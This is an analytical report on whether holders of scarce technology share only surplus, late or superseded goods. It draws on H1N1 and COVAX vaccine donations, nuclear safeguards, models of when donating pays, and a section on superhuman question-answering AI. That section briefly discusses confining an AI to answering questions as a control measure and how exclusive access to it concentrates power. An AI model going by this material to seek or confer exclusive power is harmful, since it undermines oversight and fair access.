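# Sharing only what is surplus, late or superseded: vaccines, nuclear technology and the answers of a superhuman AI

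## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

In technology sharing, those who control a scarce technology pass it, or what it produces, to those who do not. Sharing can be a gift, a sale, a licence or supervised access, and governments and companies often promise it. In December 2020, shortly before the first COVID-19 vaccination campaigns began, COVAX, the international scheme for buying and distributing the vaccines, argued that some countries had already secured enough doses to start passing some on. Storeng, Stein and de Bengy Puyvallée report in *COVAX and the many meanings of sharing* (2021) that by October 2021, governments that had pledged 1.35 billion doses had delivered less than a tenth of them. Often they gave only doses they no longer needed at home.

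Episodes like this invite a general claim about how people share scarce things. In this report, the *holder* is the state, company or group that controls the technology, and a *recipient* is a state or group that depends on the holder for access. The strong form of the claim is that holders share only what they no longer need, which one clear exception would refute. The weak form is that what holders share is usually later, older or less important than what they keep. Because the weak form allows many exceptions, it is more plausible but much harder to test. Under either form, recipients can still get something of value, since a vaccine dose that the donor did not want still protects the person who receives it.

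### Four things under one name

Storeng and colleagues complain that officials used "sharing" interchangeably with donating, transferring, swapping and redistributing, and that this obscured what COVAX was doing. The claim about holders is similarly vague, because it combines four things that can occur separately.

One is surplus, where the holder gives away units beyond what it expects to use itself. A government that has ordered far more doses than its population is likely to need may still regard none of them as spare if it has begun to consider boosters. Storeng and colleagues say that rich countries largely held back doses until they had met their own needs, including boosters. The size of the surplus therefore depended partly on what the donors decided to count as need, as well as on how many doses they had.

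Receiving a product late is a different complaint from receiving an older version. A donated vaccine dose may be the same product that the donor's own citizens received months before, so its only fault is that it came late. A manufacturer might instead ship last year's chip on the day the customer orders it, while using this year's chip at home, and then the complaint is about quality.

The claim also covers the withheld part, which would let the recipient do without the holder. A government can sell a brand-new power reactor on schedule but keep the enrichment plants that make the fuel. The buyer gets electricity but still depends on someone else's uranium. In the vaccine case, Storeng and colleagues identify the missing pieces as the knowledge, intellectual property and technology for making vaccines, and a say in the decisions. Donors could have doubled their deliveries and sped them up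 without changing any of that.

### How to measure what recipients get

*Delivery lag* is the time between the holder's own first use and the recipient's first use. How the recipient gets the technology matters as well as when. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, hiding the instrument under surgical drapes while they worked. Other practitioners got forceps only after 1723, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device that he had invented independently. The lag was over a century, and the Chamberlens had still shared nothing when it ended. When a lag ends in reinvention, it is evidence about the recipients' skill, and the holder deserves no credit for ending it.

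*Remaining life* is how long a shared item stays usable or valuable after it arrives. A vaccine's expiry date determines its remaining life. In WHO's *Joint Statement on Dose Donations of COVID-19 Vaccines to African Countries* (2021), COVAX and two African procurement and health bodies complained that most donations had come with little notice and short shelf lives. They asked for at least ten weeks of shelf life on arrival as the default. Information can expire too. A forecast of tomorrow's grain price loses its value once tomorrow comes or every other trader has seen it.

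*Generation gap* is how many versions the shared item is behind the best one the holder uses. If a firm runs the fifth version of a chip in its own data centres and exports the third, the gap is two. This is the crudest of the measures. Version numbers are partly a marketing decision, and two versions may differ by a little or a lot, so the gap means little without a performance figure. Measuring the gap also requires knowing what the holder uses, which may be better than anything it sells or admits to having.

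The three measures can point in different directions. A leftover dose of a current vaccine has a generation gap of zero, a long delivery lag and perhaps a few weeks of remaining life. An exported chip may have a generation gap of two, almost no delivery lag after that version's launch and years of remaining life. Anyone who reports only one of these numbers can often make a holder look generous or stingy by choosing which one to report.

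### Why holders hold back

The measures describe what a recipient gets. They leave open why it did not get more, and three reasons come up again and again.

The *own-need reason* is that the holder may have its own use for the thing, as when a health ministry keeps doses for its own boosters. The *relative-position reason* is that the recipient's gain would weaken the holder's lead or leverage. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says that a state that leads in AI may refuse to cooperate with a rival for fear that the rival will improve relative to the leader, and cites American export controls on advanced semiconductors as a policy explicitly designed to protect such an advantage. The *danger reason* is that recipients or third parties might do harm with the thing. *Options and Motivations for International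 AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern about powerful AI systems, which might help someone develop a biological weapon and which nobody can recall after some forms of release.

In principle, a holder's behaviour should show which reason it is acting on. A holder that holds back only to meet its own needs will share once it has enough. One concerned with relative position will keep refusing a rival long after those needs are met, while selling the same thing to an ally. One worried about danger should be more willing to share when the recipient accepts good safeguards, and should be wary of a careless ally as well as a hostile stranger.

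The danger reason and the relative-position reason are hard to separate in practice, because the same restriction can serve both, and a holder may sincerely worry about the danger while also welcoming the advantage. Dennis and colleagues give the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. States without the weapons accepted the restrictions for the sake of global security, but the restrictions have also preserved an inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear powers that has grown more contentious over time.

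The own-need reason works best for things that sharing uses up, such as vaccine doses. A holder that shares a design, software or an answer to a question still has it. For these, "what they no longer need" has to mean something like "what they no longer need to have *exclusively*", and most of the explanation has to come from relative position and danger.

### What would refute the claim

The clearest counterexample would be a holder that gives everyone its newest version at once, and Volvo is a good candidate. In 1959 its engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt. After some internal discussion, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write, the company filed an open patent that let competing carmakers use the design without paying royalties. The belt was the best available, and Volvo held back no obvious crucial part.

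Another candidate comes from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The United States still needed these devices for its own weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. Because that information stayed secret, the case counts much more against the strong form of the claim than against the weak one.

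Taken literally, then, the strong form is false. Defending it by arguing that Volvo did not really "need" exclusive rights to the belt would make the claim untestable if "need" just means whatever the holder turned out to keep.

The words "less important" expose the weak form to the same risk. Every holder keeps something back, and one can always describe what it kept as the important part. The remedy is to set a test in advance. A reasonable one is whether the recipient could carry on if the holder cut it off. A country with its own vaccine factory and the know-how to run it could carry on, but a country that relies on donated doses could not.

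Delay needs similar care. The holder has the technology first more or less by definition, so some delivery lag is inevitable and proves nothing. It helps to write the lag as

*L* = *U* + *C*,

where *U* is the time that law, logistics and safety checks would take even if the holder were in a hurry, and *C* is the time the holder adds by choice. The claim is about *C*. If *U* turns out to account for all of *L*, the case counts against the claim, however long the recipient waited.

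People will disagree about how to divide the total. Storeng and colleagues report that lawyers and diplomats needed eight months to broker the agreements with Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson that allowed European countries to pass doses on through COVAX. That delay looks like *U*. But even if the legal obstacle was real, some of the delay belongs under *C* if governments opened the talks late, or did not press hard because they were in no rush to part with the doses.

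The known cases are also a biased sample. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh chose the forceps and the seat belt because they contrast, so the pair doesn't show how often holders behave like the Chamberlens and how often like Volvo. Successful secrecy is hard to count. The Chamberlens' original forceps were found only in 1813, by a visitor to the family's old house in Essex who looked under the floorboards. But a hoarding scandal during a pandemic attracts far more study than a routine licence that satisfied everyone. It is not obvious which bias is larger.

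A brief search found no author who states the pattern across several technologies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh range widely, but they make a moral claim, that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, which does not depend on how holders usually act. Dennis and colleagues come closer, though only for AI, when they suggest that sharing may be most contentious where the capabilities matter most strategically. The generalisation therefore combines separate studies of vaccines, reactors, chips and software, most of which were written to answer other questions. The studies' results about particular cases are findings. Extending them to holders in general is an inference, and extending them to holders of a technology that may not resemble any of these cases is a weaker one.

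### Question-answering systems

The technology at the end of that last step is a *question-answering system*, an AI that only answers questions and does not act in the world itself. It is usually called an "oracle", a name that LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They worried that a superhuman AI with flawed goals would have great power to direct the future, and asked whether confining it to answering questions would make it controllable. They concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

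Bostrom returned to oracles in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he compared them with "genies", which carry out a command and then wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue long-range objectives on their own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more recent version of the oracle, a "Scientist AI" trained to have no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues concede that giving answers is also a way of influencing events, since a prediction can change the chance that the predicted thing happens.

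Much of this literature is about whether the machine would be safe, but even a perfectly obedient oracle does not settle who gets to ask the questions. According to the same summary, Bostrom's chapter acknowledges that people might misuse an oracle even if it works as intended. It also holds that oracles, genies and sovereigns could more or less emulate one another. Restricting the machine to answers limits the owner much less than it limits the machine, because an owner who wants something done in the world can ask for the blueprints and have people carry them out.

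Such a superhuman system is a source of power only when access to it is exclusive. The summary counts a pocket calculator as a narrow superintelligent oracle, but owning one doesn't let anyone dominate others, because everybody can own one. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game to isolate the effect of exclusive access.

A treasure lies in one of two places, with equal probability, and two players each choose one place to search. If exactly one of them picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise they get ½ each. With no information, each expects ½. Now let an oracle tell one player where the treasure is. That player always goes to the right place. Half the time the other player guesses wrong and the informed player takes everything; half the time the other guesses right and they split. The informed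 player expects

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾,

and the uninformed player is left with ¼. If the oracle announces the location to both, both go there, and each is back to ½. The answer is equally true in every version. All of its value to the informed player came from the other player's ignorance, and publication removes the whole of it.

Mattsson and colleagues built the game to study whether an AI can help a defender with advice that an attacker can also read. Treating the informed player as a holder and the other as a would-be recipient extends their result. The game is also constant-sum, so one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. They chose this kind of game because it allows precise definitions, and they say they do not think most real interactions are like it. A cure for a disease is not much like the treasure, because the holder's citizens are no sicker when foreigners recover too. The game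 fits what one might call a *decisive answer*, one that would change who prevails in a military, economic or political contest if only one side had it.

A holder's own need for an answer of this kind gives it little reason to withhold it, since telling someone the location does not make the holder forget it. But any real system has limited computing capacity, as Mattsson and colleagues note, so its owners must select which users to serve, and a holder may want all of that capacity for its own questions. The remaining reasons to withhold an answer are that sharing it could weaken the holder's position relative to others or be dangerous. Mattsson and colleagues also doubt that an oracle would stay unique for long, because building one is evidence that others can build one too. If they are right, how much a holder gives up by publishing an answer would depend on how soon a second system could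 produce it.

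## How a holder decides when to give something away

A holder that thinks only of its own interests will part with one more unit of something scarce when it would be better off without it. As an inequality, it releases the unit when

*g* + *c* > *u* + *r* + *h*.

On the left, *g* is the holder's gain from giving, whether in goodwill, influence or payment, and *c* is the cost of keeping the unit, including storage, expiry and disposal. On the right, *u* is the benefit the holder expects from using the unit, *r* is the relative position the holder loses if the recipient has it, and *h* is the harm the holder expects from misuse. These three terms measure the own-need, relative-position and danger reasons. The recipient's benefit counts only as part of *g*, and only if the holder cares about it or gets something in return.

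The inequality has five adjustable amounts, so one can fit it to almost any past decision. It becomes useful only with some account of how each amount changes over time.

### How the amounts change

A holder usually gains most by giving early. Recipients are more grateful for a dose, or will pay more for it, when nobody else has any to offer than when there is a glut. *Vaccine nationalism and internationalism* describes how China, India and Russia practised "vaccine diplomacy" during the COVID-19 pandemic, seeking influence through grants, commercial contracts or COVAX. A government seeking influence has a reason to give before its rivals do.

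The cost *c* of keeping a perishable unit rises as its expiry date approaches, so a unit that the holder releases because *c* has risen is likely to have little life left. But a holder can avoid much of this cost. Lampert, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2022), in *A game theoretic approach identifies conditions that foster vaccine-rich to vaccine-poor country*, point out that a government can keep its reserve as pre-purchased doses that the manufacturer supplies at short notice. No doses then expire in a warehouse, so the government is under less pressure to give.

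A holder expects to use less itself as it fills its needs and learns how large they are, though a new variant can raise its expected use again. The expected harm from misuse can move either way over time, falling if recipients adopt better safeguards and rising if the other things a wrongdoer needs become cheaper. How much relative position the holder loses by sharing depends mainly on what the recipient could get from someone else.

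### How much to keep in reserve

The standard way to work out the own-use term is often explained with a newspaper seller who must decide how many copies to buy before knowing how many customers will come. Airlines use a version of it to decide how many seats to hold back from discount passengers in case full-fare passengers book later. Donating a dose is like selling a discount seat, because it brings a small, fairly certain gain now but risks a larger loss later.

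Let *D* be the holder's own demand, which it does not yet know, and *Q* the number of units it keeps. The last unit matters only if demand exceeds the rest of the stock. If each missing unit costs the holder *s*, the last unit's expected value in own use is roughly

*u* = *s* × P(*D* > *Q*),

where P means probability. Leaving the other terms aside for the moment, the holder should keep the marginal unit while this exceeds *g*. Each further unit is less likely to come in useful than the one before, so it stops where P(*D* > *Q*) = *g*/*s*.

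An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how much the uncertainty matters. Suppose that own demand averages 100 units, with a standard deviation of 20 and a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that a shortage costs ten times the gain from giving. The holder then keeps units until the chance of running out is one in ten. For a normal distribution that point lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so it keeps

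100 + 1.28 × 20 ≈ 126.

On average, about 27 of those units will go unneeded. A careful holder can therefore be expected to have a large stock left over, which is not in itself evidence of bad faith.

Now suppose the holder learns more about its needs and the standard deviation falls to 5. It keeps 100 + 1.28 × 5 ≈ 106 units, which frees about 19, although its average need has not changed. If this happens in week 18 of a 26-week shelf life, the freed units have 8 weeks left before shipping, less than the 10 weeks that COVAX and its African partners wanted on arrival. If the holder had learned this in week 8, the units would have had 18 weeks left.

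In this example, an approaching expiry date lowers the reserve only slightly. If avoiding disposal is worth as much to the holder as the gain from giving, the left side of the inequality doubles and the acceptable chance of a shortage rises to one in five, but the reserve falls only from about 106 units to 104. Better information frees far more units here than the wish to avoid waste does.

### Late release and lasting refusal

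With relative position back in the calculation, and still leaving misuse aside, the holder keeps the marginal unit while

*s* × P(*D* > *Q*) + *r* > *g* + *c*.

If the holder considers only its own need (*r* = 0), it releases units late, once P(*D* > *Q*) is close to zero. If it also considers its relative position, and *r* is larger than *g* + *c*, it keeps refusing to release them even when it is certain that it will never use them.

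When recipients can get the same thing elsewhere, the holder can't protect its relative position by refusing to share. Refusing only loses it a sale or some goodwill. If the alternative is inferior, *r* shrinks to the advantage the holder's version has over it. If there is no alternative, *r* could stay high indefinitely. A decisive answer from a superhuman question-answering system might have no alternative for a while.

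What changed just before a release can help show whether the holder had been holding back for its own need or for relative position. A newly secure supply of its own suggests the first, and a competitor starting to supply the recipient suggests the second. In a pandemic the two often happen together, because factories expand everywhere at once, so the date of the release is weak evidence. Cases where a holder throws away usable units that a recipient has asked for are stronger evidence. The holder no longer needs those units, so something else must outweigh the gain from giving them. That might be relative position, but it might also be the cost of shipping or a contract that forbids the transfer.

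### When sharing early pays the donor

For infectious diseases, *g* has an unusual component, because a dose given abroad may prevent infections at home. Several research groups have modelled whether that benefit is large enough for a purely self-interested country to share before it has met its own needs. Sometimes it is, but they more often find that the donor should protect itself first and begin sharing well before it has vaccinated everyone.

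*Policy Response to Pandemic Influenza* (Bobashev, Cropper and colleagues, 2011) uses a simple model of two linked cities to show why a holder of drugs treats its own people first. In the model, an antiviral drug makes a sick person 40% less infectious, and each city can treat up to 60% of its cases. If neither city treats anyone, about 59% of the first city's people catch the flu and about 58% of the second's. If only the first city treats its cases, its own figure falls to 30% but its neighbour's falls only to 56%, so most of the benefit stays in the city that uses the drugs. Once the first city is treating its own cases, treatment next door lowers its infection rate further, from 30% to 24%, or from 11% to about 1% with a less contagious strain.

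They found the same order of priorities when they simulated flu spreading by air between 288 cities. Unless treatment at the source could contain the outbreak, rich countries did best to use scarce doses on their own patients. But once they had enough for their own cases, paying for extra doses in the country where the outbreak began prevented 4.76 million infections in the rich countries in a year, using about 1.92 doses for each infection prevented.

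Rotesi, Pin and colleagues (2021) asked in *National interest may require distributing COVID-19 vaccines to other countries* where 60 million spare vaccine doses would prevent the most infections in the United States if an outbreak began in low-income countries. The answer depended on herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case would infect 2.5 people in a population with no immunity, a country reaches herd immunity when fewer than 40% of its people remain susceptible.

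In this model, when 35% of Americans and 45% of people in the low-income countries were susceptible, keeping the doses cut the peak of the American outbreak by about two-thirds, while giving them away prevented the outbreak from reaching the United States at all. When 45% were susceptible in both places, keeping the doses was better, because they took the United States past the threshold. A dose becomes much less useful to the country holding it once that country reaches the threshold, long before every citizen has had one.

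Han, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all*, studied the effect of when vaccine producers start sharing. They divided the world into seven regions, four of which produced vaccines, and fitted their model to infections and vaccinations from March 2020 to July 2021. They varied how much of its own population a producer vaccinates before it starts to share, and what proportion of its new doses it shares after that. They compared each policy with one in which producers share only after vaccinating everybody at home.

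In Han and colleagues' model, sharing everything from the first day reduced infections worldwide by about 11% but raised them by about 4% in Europe and Central Asia, one of the producing regions. Producers and non-producers could both gain if sharing began at about 60% domestic coverage, and a joint gain became likely at about 80%. Under the most generous policy that benefited both, producers avoided 16.7 million infections (95% interval 8.4 to 24.9 million) and the other regions avoided only 4.3 million. Han and colleagues report that their model reproduces cumulative infections almost perfectly, but many models can do this because cumulative totals can only rise, and a good fit to the past is weak evidence about a policy that nobody tried.

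The case for sharing even earlier rests mainly on new variants. *To Give or Not To Give?* (Holleran, Martonosi and Veatch, 2023) models a donor area and a recipient area, each with 100,000 people, over 180 days. A more contagious variant appears in the recipient area after a certain number of infections there and reaches the donor area 15 days later. Vaccinating the donor area first led to 468 deaths there and 1,105 across both areas. Giving the doses away first reduced these figures to 450 and 808, because it delayed the variant from about day 42 to about day 100, and both areas had vaccinated by the time it spread.

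But 18 deaths is a small margin. When Holleran and colleagues changed their assumptions one or two at a time, vaccinating the donor first was better for the donor in 12 of 19 variations. One of those used a 360-day horizon, because giving first only postponed the second wave of deaths. Giving first was also worse for the donor when infections in its own area could produce the variant, with 583 donor deaths compared with 517 if it did not give first. Splitting the doses was not necessarily safer. In a scenario where both areas began with the same number of cases, the donor had 478 deaths if it put itself first, 498 if it put the recipient first and 531 if it split the doses equally. *International Vaccine Allocation* (2023), by the same three researchers, sets out the underlying model and reports that giving early can cut total deaths dramatically while slightly increasing the donor's own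 deaths, and only occasionally reduces them.

When the benefits of sharing are delayed, the decision also depends on how much a government values the future. Freedman, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Economic factors promoting vaccine nationalism in the face of viral evolution*, modelled a vaccine-producing country that gives future infections less weight than present ones. Sharing increases the country's infections in the first two years but reduces later waves of variants. Its best policy is to share about 30% of its doses if it discounts the future at 1% a year, and none at 20%.

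A less contagious virus changes this result. When each case would infect 1.5 others in a population without immunity, equal sharing lowers the chance of a vaccine-evading variant from 18% to 2%. The benefit comes so soon that the discount rate hardly matters. When each case would infect two others, sharing 40% of the doses lowers the chance only from 40% to 37%, and the donor gains mostly from smaller variant waves later.

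In Freedman and colleagues' model, the recipient also decides how many doses to prepare for, since it has to pay for refrigeration and delivery. If distributing a dose costs it more than about 1.25 times what an infection costs, it prepares for fewer doses than the producer would like to give, and the producer keeps the rest. An outsider who saw only the size of the donation might blame the producer's greed. Both countries could do better if the producer helped pay for distribution and the recipient accepted more doses, but neither gains by moving first.

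### Several donors

When one rich country donates vaccines and makes a new variant less likely, all rich countries benefit, but only the donor loses its reserve. Lampert and colleagues modelled this problem with two to ten rich countries that had already vaccinated their own populations. Each country has two spare doses per person, which would protect it against future variants, and can donate none, one or both. A country with a spare dose still suffers some of the harm from an outbreak, because administering the dose takes time.

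Putting numbers into their formula shows the effect of scale. Suppose the world would expect one dangerous variant a year without donations, and a country with a spare dose still suffers 40% of the loss from an unprotected outbreak. If the combined surplus could vaccinate three-quarters of the world's unvaccinated people, each donor's expected loss is 0.37 of the loss from an unprotected outbreak when all donors keep everything, 0.26 when all give half and 0.22 when all give everything. If the surplus could reach only a tenth of those people, the figures are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.59. A small surplus does too little abroad to justify giving up protection at home, so self-interested donors may give nothing when supplies are scarcest.

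Even where giving is best for the donors as a group, it is harder to sustain when there are more of them, because each country gets less of the benefit from its own donation but gives up just as much per person. But one country's donation can also make the next more worthwhile, because it brings the world closer to containing the disease. Sun, Yang and de Véricourt (2009) modeled antiviral stockpiles as a game of this kind in *Selfish Drug Allocation for Containing an International Influenza Pandemic at the Onset*. Medical Xpress' *Sharing Scarce Flu Vaccine May Be Best* (2009) reports their conclusion that donating can be in everyone's selfish interest, but that without coordination every country may decide not to donate, and none would then gain by donating alone. *A Game-Theoretic Model of International Influenza Vaccination Coordination* proposes a contract between countries to reduce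 the resulting waste, in effect using payment to raise *g*.

Lampert and colleagues roughly compared their model's predictions for COVID-19 with what governments did. They predicted that the United States and the European Union would donate part of their surplus vaccines. By April 2022 the two had donated about 900 million doses, somewhat less than predicted. This mildly supports the model, but governments could have donated that amount for many other reasons.

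None of these models includes a loss to the donor when the recipient becomes healthier or stronger, or any misuse, so *r* and *h* in the inequality are zero. That is reasonable for most vaccine donations, but it means that even the most favourable results give little reason to expect a holder to share a technology early when its main value is an advantage over the recipient.

### Limits of the calculation

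Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the countries in their model are perfectly rational and fully understand the epidemic, which was true of no real country in 2021. Officials within a government may also have different incentives. The health minister may be blamed for a shortage, while the foreign minister is thanked for a donation. If the official in charge of the stock considers a shortage a hundred times worse than a missed chance to give, while the country as a whole would consider it ten times worse, the reserve in the earlier example rises from 126 to about 147. People also depart from the rule in the opposite direction, since in laboratory versions of the newspaper seller's problem they tend to choose a stock too close to average demand.

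Duties to citizens raise a more basic difficulty. *Intellectual Property Rights and Global Access to Health Technologies During Pandemics* notes that states have human-rights obligations to their own populations, which include providing accessible vaccines. A large enough gain can outweigh a loss, but it is not supposed to override a duty so easily. For a government that believes it must offer every citizen a dose before exporting any, the inequality applies only to the doses left over. Such a government will release doses late, like one with a high *u*, but it should respond much less to an offer of money or influence.

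Sun and colleagues show when a government's duty to its own citizens conflicts with the global interest. A central plan for allocating drugs would sometimes leave every country better off, but in other cases minimising infections worldwide would require some countries to sacrifice part of their own population. *How Can We Prevent a Resurgence of Vaccine Nationalism?* argues that medical ethics favours the people at highest risk wherever they live, but that unemployment, hunger and lost schooling make it harder to say whether a government is wrong to put its own citizens first.

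## Vaccine doses released after the donors' own needs were met

Since 2009, governments have twice had to choose between keeping pandemic vaccine and giving it away, first with H1N1 influenza and then with COVID-19. In some of the models above, a self-interested donor can gain by sharing before it has vaccinated everyone at home. Most real donors waited until demand at home was falling.

### The 2009 influenza pandemic

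The first cases of a new H1N1 influenza virus, often called swine flu, appeared in Mexico and California in April 2009. WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June, and the first vaccine became available in the United States in October, according to *US Public Support for Vaccine Donation to Poorer Countries*. By then rich countries had placed large advance orders. Fidler (2010) writes in *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* that they bought virtually everything the manufacturers could make, which left most other countries dependent on donations.

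Manufacturers made the first offers. Sanofi-Aventis promised WHO 100 million doses and GlaxoSmithKline promised 50 million. The industry's international federation, IFPMA, claimed in *Research-based pharmaceutical industry welcomes main conclusions of 2009 flu pandemic response* (2011) that manufacturers had committed more than 80% of WHO's target of 200 million doses. But according to Fidler, the companies initially set no delivery date, so they could supply their paying customers first and still keep the promise.

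Nine governments made their own pledge on 17 September. The White House's *President Announces Plan to Expand Fight Against Global H1N1 Pandemic* (2009) committed the United States to making 10% of its vaccine supply available through WHO, alongside Australia, Brazil, France, Italy, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It was unclear how many doses the United States would give. BioCentury's *U.S., others to donate flu vaccines* (2009) reported that the country had ordered 195 million doses, which would make the donation 19.5 million, but an American embassy statement in the Kyiv Post put it at 25 million.

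Fidler points out that rich countries agreed to donate only after researchers had found that most adults needed one dose rather than two, which roughly doubled the supply, and data from both hemispheres had shown that the virus was mild. Both findings reduced the number of doses a donor might need at home. This behavior fits the stock rule, under which a holder releases units as its own expected demand falls and becomes more certain. When the White House made its pledge, it also assured Americans that everyone in the country who wanted the vaccine would be able to get it.

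Production then fell about 10 million doses short of the 40 million the American government had expected by the end of October. KFF's *U.S. Won’t Donate H1N1 Vaccine To Developing Countries*, a news summary from an American health policy organisation, records that on 28 October the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, postponed the donation until at-risk Americans had received the vaccine. In September the government had instead promised to release doses as they became available.

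It is hard to see how the United States was protecting its relative position here, since it gained no advantage from leaving Mongolia unprotected. Countries with vaccine also put their own citizens ahead of rich allies. Fidler reports that Australia told its manufacturer CSL to meet domestic needs before exporting vaccine to the United States, and that Canada chose a Canadian supplier because it feared that foreign governments would restrict exports.

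The first WHO shipment was due in Mongolia on 7 January 2010, just under seven months after the pandemic was declared. Porter, Goldin and colleagues (2020), in *Does having a seasonal influenza program facilitate pandemic preparedness?*, say that WHO had no vaccine to deploy until more than seven months after the declaration. Those first doses came from manufacturers, and Miller (2010), in *H1N1 Vaccine Reaching Poorer Nations as Flu Fears Continue to Wane*, reported that none of the governments that had pledged vaccine had yet delivered any.

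Some countries already had more vaccine than they wanted. According to Miller, Germany and the Netherlands planned to sell their excess, and France, which had vaccinated about 5 million people, was cancelling 50 million of the 94 million doses it had ordered. Three weeks later, Canada offered WHO five million doses from what KFF's *Canada To Donate 5M Doses Of H1N1 Vaccine To WHO* described as its current surplus, after declining to pledge any during its own shortage. France's decision shows that surplus doses do not automatically reach recipients, because a government can avoid paying for doses by cancelling its order but gets only goodwill for donating them.

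Deliveries rose slowly after that. *WHO: Donated H1N1 vaccine supplied to 56 countries* (2010), from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, reports a total of 37.87 million doses by 18 June. By 2 August, according to WHO's *H1N1 Pandemic Vaccine Deployment Update* (2010), 60.5 million doses had reached 65 countries. Donors had by then pledged about 200 million doses and signed agreements for 122 million. The pandemic officially ended on 10 August, and the programme finished in November after delivering 78 million doses to 77 countries, 39% of the amount pledged.

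Just under half of those 78 million doses had therefore arrived by mid-June 2010, eight months after vaccination began in the United States. Porter and colleagues found that every shipment came after the first global peak of the disease. Most of the donated vaccine arrived too late to prevent any of the deaths in the pandemic's first 12 months. *PIPDeploy*, a paper about a vaccine-planning exercise, cites an estimate of 284,000 such deaths worldwide.

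Late doses were also less likely to be useful. Where Porter and colleagues had data, recipients used 83% of the vaccine that arrived in the earliest delivery period, 72% in the next and 48% of what arrived after the pandemic had ended. These are totals across countries, and the difference in median use between countries was not statistically significant. A government would also have good reason to use fewer doses once the disease had become less common.

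### How much of the 2009 delay belonged to recipients

WHO's requirements and regulatory problems in recipient countries also contributed to this delay. Before WHO would send vaccine, a country had to request it, sign an agreement and submit a plan for distributing it. Of the 97 eligible countries, 83 submitted a plan. Porter and colleagues found that 44 of the 77 countries that eventually received vaccine had regulatory delays, often because officials were unfamiliar with influenza vaccine or had no procedure for emergency approval. At any given time, a country with such a delay was 0.4 times as likely to get its first shipment as one without. Countries that already vaccinated against seasonal influenza were 2.4 times as likely to get theirs as those that did not.

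In early 2010, the main cause of delay seems to have shifted from a shortage of donated vaccine to the recipients' preparations. Until January, WHO had no doses to send, so even a country that had met the requirements would still have had to wait. By the end of that month, KFF reported, 94 million doses were available for countries that had met them, more than the programme ever delivered.

Most of the delay that holders chose (*C*) came before January, and much of the unavoidable delay (*U*) came after it. But the two were connected, because ministries had less reason to hurry once the worst of the outbreak had passed. In January the head of WHO's vaccine initiative told Miller that the outcry she had heard from countries near the peak had already faded.

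Some people doubted that the donations deserved such priority. Fidler, in *International Law and Equitable Access to Vaccines and Antivirals*, quotes Christopher Murray, a specialist in measuring disease, who questioned a UN appeal for $1.5 billion for swine flu when the world spent about $22 billion on all global health problems. Murray preferred to spend money on mothers and children. Fidler adds that if a country lacks the staff to give vaccinations, sending it vaccine could make distribution more equitable without doing much to control the disease. These objections are stronger for a mild virus than for a deadly one, and they do not explain why donors were late in sending the vaccine they had promised.

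Fidler also expected a more severe strain to make rich countries guard their freedom of action more closely, and he thought it was misguided to hope that a crisis would produce a breakthrough. He made this prediction before the next pandemic, which was far more severe.

### COVAX and its principles

COVAX began in 2020 as a joint buyer of vaccines. WHO led it together with Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. Its purchasing arm signed contracts with manufacturers on behalf of 177 countries. Richer participants paid for their own doses, and donors paid for doses for 92 low- and middle-income economies.

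COVAX aimed to vaccinate at least 20% of the population in each participating country. But many rich countries had signed their own contracts before COVAX had the money to do so, and some governments restricted exports. COVAX could not buy enough doses, so in December 2020 it asked the countries ahead of it in the queue to share theirs.

COVAX published five principles for donating doses but had no power to enforce them. Donated doses should be safe and effective, with WHO's approval. They should come early, ideally from the first quarter of 2021. Manufacturers should ship them directly to recipients, in large and predictable quantities, and donors should not earmark them for particular countries. COVAX would use an algorithm to propose how many doses each country received, based on its population, vaccination coverage and capacity to use them, and 12 independent experts would review the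 proposal.

De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng (2022), in *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity*, examined how far donors followed the principles. They took the 2021 figures from UNICEF's vaccine dashboard on 3 January 2022. The dashboard covers deliveries through COVAX and uses media reports to count direct donations between governments. They compared deliveries with COVAX's list of pledges and drew on 26 interviews and many official documents.

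COVAX delivered 910 million doses in 2021, less than half of the two billion it had planned. Of these, 543 million, or 60%, were donations. Direct gifts between governments brought the total donated to 776 million, compared with 9.25 billion doses administered worldwide that year. The United States gave 41% of all donated doses and Germany 11%.

### When the donations came

France sent the first donated shipment, of 105,600 doses, in April 2021. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng found that substantial deliveries began only in the second half of the year, when donors had largely met domestic demand for two doses per adult. In June, Gavi's chief executive, Seth Berkley, had urged donors to give immediately and through the third quarter, because COVAX expected plenty of vaccine from its own contracts by the fourth. More than half of the year's donations to COVAX arrived in the last six weeks.

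About half of the donated H1N1 doses had arrived by eight months after vaccination began in the United States. Donated COVID-19 doses took longer to reach that share, more than eleven months from the start of the first campaigns, even counting only those delivered in 2021. COVAX, however, moved about seven times as many donated doses as the 2009 programme.

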